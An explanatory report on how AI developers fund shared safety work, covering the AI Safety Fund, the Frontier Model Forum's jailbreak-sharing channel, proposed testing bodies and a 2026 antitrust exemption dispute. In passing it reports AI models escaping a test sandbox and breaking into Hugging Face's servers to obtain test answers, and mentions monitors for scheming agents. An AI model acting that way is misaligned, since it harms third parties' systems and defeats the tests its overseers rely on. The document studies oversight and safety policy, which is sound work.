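Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. Earlier that year they had promised the White House they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund was partly a way of keeping that promise. Some of the money came from philanthropists: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not say how much each donor gave. It now puts the total at $12 million, so the four companies paid at most $3 million each on average.

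The fund has made two rounds of grants. In 2024 it gave $4 million to 12 recipients it approached directly. In late 2024 it opened a competition, which drew more than 100 proposals. About a year later, in November 2025, it awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 of them. The average grant rose from about $330,000 in the first round to about $470,000 in the second.

Most of the money has gone to evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the non-profit SecureBio asks a model 322 questions about practical problems in virus experiments, many with photographs or microscope images. A model that answers well could help a legitimate scientist or someone trying to make a weapon. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts covering the steps of an attack with bacteria. It was withholding the prompts pending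 a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

The later grants listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* cover a wider range. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue aims their users don't share. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. But none of the 11 project titles mentions interpretability, and Apollo's monitors are "black box", meaning they work without looking inside the model. A fund of this size also couldn't have paid for secure compute on a useful scale.

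The fund required little of its donors apart from money. Under the rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, grantees could study only models that companies had already deployed, so donors did not have to show anyone an unreleased model. Developers that gave nothing can also benefit, since SecureBio's test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The donors evidently accepted some free-riding, as did the drug companies in the SNP Consortium, which also joined at small cost.

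The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, originally ran the fund with an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the donors' own industry body, took over. It now manages grants to people who test the donors' models. There is no sign that the Forum has steered money away from questions that are awkward for the donors, but researchers who hope for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass them.

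The AI Safety Fund is small compared with earlier industrial pools. SEMATECH's largest members each paid about $15 million a year, more than the fund has raised in total. Contributions to the Structural Genomics Consortium were closer in size. Its company members each paid €5 million for a phase of about five years, or roughly €1 million a year. The four AI companies would each have paid about as much if they had supplied the whole fund without philanthropists. However, the drug companies had more partners and renewed their commitments.

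In 2026, two of the AI Safety Fund's donors, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab credits and other help with a face value of up to £200 million, roughly 20 times the whole fund. Even if the real cost to them is much lower, developers could probably afford to put more into the fund. They may find it easier to give compute than cash, and may prefer paying for defences against disease to paying for tests of their own products.

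The two rounds total about $9.2 million. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. Little of the fund remains, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### Dues and warnings at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is itself a small consortium. The fund's four corporate donors founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. To qualify, a company must be able to build or deploy a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a member must also have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, and must support the Forum financially for at least three years. No Chinese developer is a member, and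 neither is Elon Musk's xAI.

Each voting member appoints one director. The Forum's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, shows $2 million in dues for the year to June 2024. Revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million. The Forum had four founders and later six members, so both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 each, as would the $500,000 it was still owed in June 2024. If that is right, Anthropic pays as much as Google, a far larger company, whereas SEMATECH scaled its dues to sales. Equal fees suit equal votes, but they also limit the budget, because every member pays only what the least willing member will accept.

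The Forum spent just over $1 million in that first year, about a fifth of it on legal fees. It mostly pays for staff, working groups and published advice on testing models and managing risks. It has a policy against lobbying, so it avoids the conflict of interest that the oil spill commission saw in the American Petroleum Institute.

The Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive service is a confidential channel between competitors. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards); attempts to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers.

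Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Under the agreement, it can send the exact prompts to the five other members, which can test them on their own models and fix any models that fail. The other members don't have to find the flaw themselves, and nobody has to publish prompts that attackers could use. But only members receive these warnings, so a startup outside the group with the same flaw would not be told.

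Members can also free-ride on each other, because the agreement is voluntary and a company could read every warning without contributing any. It is hard to tell whether they do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer, but it gives no figures. The full agreement is not public either, as the comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

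Members have also begun using the channel to develop shared tools, including evaluation datasets and guidance for "dual-use" prompts, which a biologist or security engineer might send for good reasons and an attacker for bad ones. These datasets are the closest thing the developers have to a jointly built evaluation. The Forum wants to give non-members access to some tools of this kind without releasing them publicly, and to try sharing information with other frontier developers. Including those developers would protect more models but weaken the incentive to pay dues.

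### An exchange of access between OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to test their public models. They created no joint fund and lent no staff to a common project, and each kept its own tests. The exercise does show that two close rivals will let each other look for faults in their products, which chipmakers and drug companies rarely had to do.

An exchange is easy to start because it needs no budget, board or office, but the number of tests grows quickly as more companies join. Two developers that test each other run two sets of tests, while six that all test one another run 30, since each has five rivals to examine. A joint laboratory would need only six. Some of the extra tests are useful, because different teams overlook different things. But a developer with few testers, or with a model that doesn't interest its rivals, has little to offer in return,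 and any company can leave as soon as the results become embarrassing.

### Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded tester

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body that would test every frontier model sold in the United States. He took as his model FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which the industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out how it would work:

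1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold counts as frontier-class, whichever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
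4. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a legal condition of selling the model in the United States.
5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weakness that comes to light.

At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. That coordination would raise the same legal problem as the joint-clearance clause.

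Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, and says the funding would have to be substantial because the body would need excellent researchers and enough compute for large-scale tests. The Forum's $3 million a year would pay for little of either. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

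The idea won quick support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it opens (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

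Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The SEC would have supervised the new body. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to an industry's self-regulator.

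### The September plan, without the government

The White House plan stalled. The journalist 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), while Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

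Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first details. The three companies planned to launch a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. At the end of September it was still a plan, and a working group was discussing possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached.

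According to 李, the authority would have four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn developers' existing promises, which are often vague, into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit them.

None of these jobs requires the authority to test models, and the working group had not decided whether it should do such testing itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add their own tests. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked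 for Anthropic.

The size of the pooled investment would depend largely on whether the authority runs the tests itself. If it only writes standards and approves auditors, it can manage with a modest staff, and developers would share the cost of the rules but each pay their own auditor. If it also runs the tests, it needs compute, secure premises and researchers who could earn far more at the companies they examine, but it would do the work once instead of leaving each developer to buy it separately.

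The working group had not settled the terms of membership either, so it had presumably not decided how to split the costs. It expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to their models later if they reached the threshold. This is an awkward start for a scheme that depends on wide coverage. Meta already pays dues to the Forum, and with three founders paying instead of six members, each would have to pay twice as much for the same budget. Meta and the other excluded developers would still benefit from any public trust the authority earned for the industry.

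### Can an industry pay its own examiner?

The most common objection to the plan is that a body funded by developers will be lenient with them, and critics point to FINRA itself as evidence. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement there who thought its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokers as "restricted", but it gave no firm the label in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which believed that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in investment disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault with brokers, but the absence of any labels that year still counts against the model.

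FINRA also has advantages that the September plan lacks. The SEC supervises it, and American securities firms generally must join it to do business with the public. The nuclear industry's inspectors similarly have the backing of a regulator and an insurer. The planned authority would have neither a regulator nor an insurer behind it, and the September reports did not say what it could do to a developer that failed a test or refused to take one. A founder that disliked its results could presumably withdraw, which would cut the budget by a third if the three founders had contributed equally.

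Hassabis's design partly answers this objection, since secret tests and independent directors would make it harder for developers to weaken the examination. The September reports do not make clear how much of his design will survive. The independent directors would also need a board majority and a budget that donors could not cut after a bad result, but Hassabis promises neither.

A better reply is that the realistic alternative is also weak. A voluntary examiner with good staff might find more than a government centre that keeps losing its director. Kahn sets out the case against FINRA at length but still concludes that something like it may be the most the current administration will allow.

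Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads research at the non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but he wants independent audits of compliance and a precise timetable for making the rules compulsory. Hassabis had proposed moving to compulsory testing but set no date. That step needs a law or a regulator, so the September plan leaves out the part of his proposal that would have stopped developers from free-riding or ignoring the results. The founders could still publish standards good enough for Congress to adopt later, but Congress could equally treat the authority as proof that no law was needed. Similarly, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating a new organisation.

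### Smaller and open-weight developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The antitrust questions he raised became part of a wider dispute. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with all three founders. But a market leader can gain from a demanding rule even if its reasons for supporting the rule are sincere. Suppose outside audits and tests cost $5 million for each new model. That is 0.05 percent of annual sales for a developer that sells $10 billion a year, and 5 percent for one that sells $100 million.

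Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier threshold, which would protect most startups and universities but not a small company that builds an unusually good model. The authority would also set the threshold itself. If larger members paid more towards a common laboratory, the small company could have its model tested at little or no cost. This is one advantage of shared testing over a rule that makes every developer hire its own auditor.

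Developers that publish their weights also worry about tests of whether safeguards hold up. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so almost every open-weight model could fail such a test, however carefully it was built. Its developer would regard the test as a ban. The test would still measure a real problem, because a company cannot recall weights once people have copied them. That also makes it more important to examine an open model before release than a closed one. A fair standard would probably measure what a model can do without any safeguards, then set different conditions for open and closed models. Open-weight developers are more likely to accept such a standard if they help to write it. Hassabis offered them seats on the board, but the three founders began designing the authority without them.

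Leaving them out also limits what the authority can achieve. Kahn says Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot would have little reason to submit its next model to a voluntary body founded by its American rivals.

### Contributions of code and expertise

AI companies have also contributed to other common projects, mostly in kind.

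| Arrangement | What companies contribute | Purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Part of $12 million in total | Grants to outside researchers | Meridian at first, now the Forum |
| Frontier Model Forum | Dues of $2 million to $3 million a year in total | Advice, working groups and confidential warnings | One director for each voting member |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million in credits, access and support | Defence against biological threats | An independent non-profit |
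| Open Secure AI Alliance | Software | Security tools and incident reports | Nvidia and four other companies led the first proposal |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not settled | Standards, incident rules, approval of auditors and perhaps testing | Not settled |

The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen organisations and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members contribute software. Microsoft, for example, supplied PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon supplied a language for specifying what a program may do. A company gives up very little by sharing code it has already written, which helps explain the alliance's fast growth. Outsiders may benefit a good deal from the code, but donated software reflects what each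 company needed, and somebody has to pay to maintain it.

The alliance also proposed a confidential channel for reporting incidents in which AI agents misbehave or come close to causing harm. It would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and identify recurring failures. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by early August, so the industry could end up with two channels and only a few companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, connected to both.

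An incident in July shows why that matters. During an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped a closed system and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test answers. Hugging Face then helped to draft the alliance's reporting scheme, while OpenAI belonged only to the Forum's. Other developers would want information from both companies, because OpenAI could study how the models escaped and Hugging Face could study how they broke into its servers.

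OpenAI does support another shared project, Appia, which is writing open specifications that outside assessors can use to check AI systems against international standards. OpenAI argues in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that common specifications would let different organisations reuse the same evidence. The planned authority would also set standards and approve auditors, so unless the two projects agreed on their requirements, a developer could have to pay for two audits of the same model.

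## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI developers

AI developers had pooled little money for safety work by 2026, and some said that antitrust law was one reason. In July two senators proposed to exempt certain joint work on AI security. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to slow down and asked the government to let rivals discuss how. Six days later, subscribers sued four developers, alleging that they had already made an illegal agreement. People on both sides often failed to distinguish whether rivals may share the cost of safety work from whether they may agree to develop AI more slowly.

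### What the bill would exempt

Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill, S. 5105, in the Senate on 23 July, with support from a member of each party in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could work on together:

1. theft, copying, weaponisation or concealed development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, in a way that seriously threatens national security
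2. substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking weapons
3. disruption of critical infrastructure that would probably have a significant effect on security or public health
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
5. AI that improves itself or other AI and so creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
6. weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

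These cover most of what developers currently test frontier models for. They leave out everyday errors, discrimination and fraud, so a consortium that also tested chatbots for bad medical advice could not claim the exemption for that work.

The bill would let companies address a covered risk by giving one another information or "assistance", or by agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Assistance includes "software, hardware, data, personnel, and other resources", so one developer could lend engineers to a joint project, as SEMATECH's members did, or supply it with chips. The definition does not mention money, although "other resources" probably includes it.

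Either way, they would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct could have another purpose, though the bill gives no percentage. A company claiming the exemption would also have to prove its good faith and its purpose under the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. A plaintiff could still sue, and the company might have to hand over years of internal documents before a judge decided whether the exemption applied.

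### A shared laboratory and its by-products

Suppose four developers spend $40 million a year on a joint laboratory. They put $30 million into tests for weapons and hacking, $6 million into research on models that evade human control, and $4 million into a benchmark that helps customers compare how well models do office work. The first two projects easily qualify for the bill's exemption, but the benchmark does not. If a court judged each project separately, only the benchmark would lose the exemption. If it judged the laboratory as a whole, it would have to decide whether a tenth of the budget was insubstantial. The developers could avoid the problem by paying for the benchmark under a separate contract.

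A shared library of interpretability tools would be harder to fit within the exemption. A tool that reveals why a model deceives its users may also reveal why it makes mistakes in spreadsheets. The exemption depends on purpose rather than effects, so an accidental benefit to products would not necessarily disqualify the library. But a court would infer the purpose partly from internal documents, and an email from a product manager asking for the tool could weaken the defence.

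Each company that receives information or assistance must also use it for security and have reasonable controls that limit other uses. A member that gave its product engineers free use of the library would probably lose its own exemption, though the others might keep theirs. These controls would be hard to reconcile with the European exemption for joint research, which generally requires that members be able to use the results commercially.

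The same test would restrict the use of a guarded data centre. Protecting unreleased weights from theft is a covered purpose, and members could contribute chips, guards and staff. But idle chips are expensive, so members would be tempted to train commercial models on them between tests. It would be hard to argue that a facility that spent 40 percent of its time on ordinary training had an exclusive security purpose.

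The exemption for information and assistance does not permit exchanges of price or cost information, even if the project needs them. Congress presumably doesn't mean to stop members from discussing their joint laboratory's budget. But developers that contribute compute instead of cash will want to know what each contribution cost, and rivals could learn a lot from that figure about a developer's main expense. An independent accountant could value the contributions without circulating the details.

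A venture that failed the bill's tests would not automatically be illegal, because existing law would still apply to it. A consortium might therefore use the 1984 Act for its laboratory, since that Act is more lenient about cost information, and use the new exemption for urgent help between members, such as sending engineers to a rival that has just lost its weights.

### Agreed delays

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. The bill would remove that obstacle for some pauses. Before starting a pause, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and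 the bill sets no limit on how long a pause could last.

The notice would stay secret, even from freedom-of-information requests. This is reasonable because the notice might describe a way to misuse a model, but customers and smaller rivals might not find out that the leading developers had agreed to hold back. Felstead's proposed amendment to the 1984 Act, by contrast, would require a pause to be transparent and time-limited.

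The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The government could also stop a sincere agreement by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, if four American developers paused and a Chinese company took the lead, officials might argue that the pause had worsened the first risk on the list.

Under the bill, the exemption for information and assistance does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts. The bill has no such clause for delays. Companies that used a delay to divide a market would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could easily make that explicit. An American exemption would not protect developers from antitrust action by the European Commission.

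The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) does not mention agreed delays in its summary of the main provisions. It quotes a Google executive who welcomed the chance to collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks", which could include shared evaluations. Encode AI, a campaign group, argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

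### The case that Schnabel and Crane make

Tim Schnabel, who runs the Law Reform Institute, and his co-author Crane set out the fullest argument for the bill in Just Security. The institute developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors.

Their main example is distillation, in which a company sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Each American developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. If developers compared network addresses and patterns of behaviour, they might recognise the same attacker at several companies. But Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months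 to 4–6 months.

Schnabel and Crane also describe cases in which developers might need to agree on a delay. Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. A limited release achieves much less if a rival releases a similar model to everyone, because Chinese developers could distil the rival's model instead. In another case, the government asks developers to let it examine new models for 30 days before release. Even if several were willing to allow 90 days, each might refuse to do so alone, because it would give the others a two-month lead.

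Schnabel and Crane accept that official guidance would help, but they don't think it would be enough. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The agencies' statement could not have protected companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Schnabel and Crane concede that the 2015 law may have changed little about what was legal, but say it made companies far more certain.

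Much of their evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation comes from developers' public requests and their employees' private remarks. Companies that don't want to cooperate may prefer to blame the law, and Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Meserole's testimony is more convincing because it identifies a specific discussion that didn't happen, although he also speaks for the industry.

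None of this shows that developers need an exemption to fund a laboratory together. They would have time for the contracts and official reviews that are too slow during an attack.

### Amodei's essay and the talks between rivals

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay urging developers to restrain their most advanced systems so that researchers could understand the dangers better. He recognised the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate "or at least enable" safety discussions between the companies. Officials would not have to attend, but they would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of conversation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

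Altman, however, disagreed with Amodei about the law, saying that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The following Tuesday his policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane also saw no need for a waiver. The three companies were also planning their standards body at the time.

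Lehane cited aviation as a precedent and said that airlines may share sensitive information to improve safety. The comparison supports joint testing and warnings about dangerous flaws. It offers much less support for slowing development, since airlines that share safety information do not agree to fly fewer planes. Amodei and Lehane may have reached different conclusions about the law partly because Amodei was writing about the pace of development, while Lehane was describing cooperation on safety in general.

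The political response was mostly discouraging. On the Monday, President Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a hoax. His attorney general, Todd Blanche, would not take a position on an exemption before consulting the rest of the administration (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it would be hard to pass any AI legislation in the near term.

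The exemption seemed most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Schiff–Banks bill had been added to it. But according to Claims Journal, there was only a slim chance that any of the AI proposals would pass before the end of 2026. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

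### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed, mainly through Amodei's essay and the other executives' public replies, to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

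According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint also cites an earlier statement, from July, in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs treat this statement as the start of the coordination.

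The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with a private agreement. They do not object if a company chooses to slow down on its own, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through agreements among themselves. So their objection concerns safety as well as the price of subscriptions.

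The alleged agreement looks like the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, because four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything. The July statement mainly asked the government to act, and the plaintiffs accept that such requests are legitimate. The private talks that Lehane disclosed could matter more, but only if the companies discussed the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, by comparing the models subscribers got with better ones that might have existed.

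If subscribers could prove all this, the damages could be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and an agreement made the service worth 5 percent less. Each would lose $12, for a total of $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. Few subscribers would sue individually over $12, but a class action would combine their claims.

The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment the day after the filing. By early December, no formal answer from them or court ruling seems to have become public. Altman's remark about not needing an exemption suggests OpenAI thinks its cooperation is legal, but doesn't show what defence the company will use in court.

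Even if the Schiff–Banks bill had been law, the essay and replies would not have qualified as an exempt delay without prior notice to the Justice Department. A general promise to slow down might also have been too vague, because the notice must describe a specific risk.

As Huamani describes it, the complaint does not challenge joint testing or shared costs, but it could still discourage them. While a court decides whether the companies' conversations amounted to an agreement, their lawyers may well advise against further meetings, including those about a laboratory budget.

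### Why critics opposed an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity. His suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. But it applies less to OpenAI, which supported legislation while saying that it needed no waiver. Ferguson also isn't against all joint work, since he had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration.

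By October developers had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (in business, a moat is a lasting barrier to competitors). This request seems to go well beyond the waiver for certain conversations that Amodei had described a month earlier.

A voluntary slowdown would not obviously give the four leading developers a moat, because competitors that did not slow down would have time to catch up. The leaders would gain a moat if the government also imposed the slowdown on other developers or required tests that only the leaders could afford. The accusation is therefore stronger against an exemption combined with new regulation, which was Ferguson's point, than against an exemption alone.

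In September, the European Union's competition chief argued that competition in AI mitigates risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, Law360 reports. Competition can help because customers can leave a careless developer and rivals have a reason to expose one another's faults. But it also gives each developer less time to test its models, which is why Amodei wanted a slowdown. A shared laboratory could preserve most of competition's benefits if members still ran their own tests and decided separately when to release a model.

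In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They also propose a structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington, so they evidently oppose the exemption but not every conversation between rivals. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was referring to the same request when he called the leading developers a cartel.

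The antitrust specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel mostly preferred guidance from the agencies. One respondent said guidance was easier than a statute to change or withdraw as technology changed. Another wanted the agencies to answer promptly when companies asked about their own plans. A third doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption but had little confidence in the current agencies either. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber does not name the respondents or count their answers, so the panel shows only roughly what specialists think. The respondents also weren't asked about a jointly funded laboratory, which most of them would presumably find less troubling.

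The guidance that they wanted had not arrived by early December, although the administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

### Which arguments apply to cost-sharing and which to slowing down

| Argument | Sharing the cost of safety work | Agreeing to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| No company will do enough alone | Applies, because others can use the results without paying | Applies, because a company that slows down alone loses ground |
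| Fear of lawsuits deters cooperation | Applies weakly, because existing law already protects joint research | Applies strongly, because a court may condemn the agreement per se |
| Customers would get less for their money | Applies only if members also coordinate prices or limit their products | Applies directly, and is the subscribers' main claim |
| The leaders would protect their position | Applies if outsiders cannot use tests that customers expect | Applies mainly if outsiders have to slow down or meet costly rules too |
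| Guidance would be enough | Probably true for most projects | Doubtful, because guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs |

Felstead lists pooled resources and joint testing among the kinds of cooperation that antitrust fears may discourage. Those fears may well deter cautious company lawyers, but developers have already set up a research fund and an industry body without an exemption. For a laboratory, the dispute is therefore mostly about how much reassurance companies need before jointly funding one, which is probably legal.

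People disagree about who should decide on a slowdown. Amodei wanted the companies to work it out with the government's permission. The subscribers think each company should decide for itself unless Congress changes the law. One of the Chamber's respondents thought developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulators to set rules in advance. More legal certainty would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how far to trust the companies.

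The two questions overlap if a laboratory's results trigger a joint pause, because a lawsuit over the pause could expose the records of the whole project. Members would be safer if they kept any agreement to pause in a separate document.

Congress could separate the questions in the same way, because the bill puts information and assistance in one paragraph and delays in another. Passing only the first paragraph would give a joint laboratory most of what the bill offers and avoid most of the critics' objections. It would not help with Schnabel and Crane's examples of limited releases and longer government reviews. Congress could deal with the reviews by requiring every frontier developer to allow 90 days for government review, so that no developer would fall behind its rivals by agreeing to a longer one.

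## What it would take to fund evaluations, interpretability tools and secure compute together

Even with a complete antitrust exemption, developers would still have to decide what to buy together and how to split the cost. Evaluations need skilled staff and a growing amount of computing power. Interpretability research also depends mainly on staff, but some of the most useful work needs access to private model weights. Secure compute needs a building, guards and expensive chips before anyone can use it. Developers would probably need a different arrangement for each, even if the same companies paid for all three.

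### Who tests frontier models, and what it costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people outside the developers test frontier models full-time, including those who work for governments. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20.

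Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. Its American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

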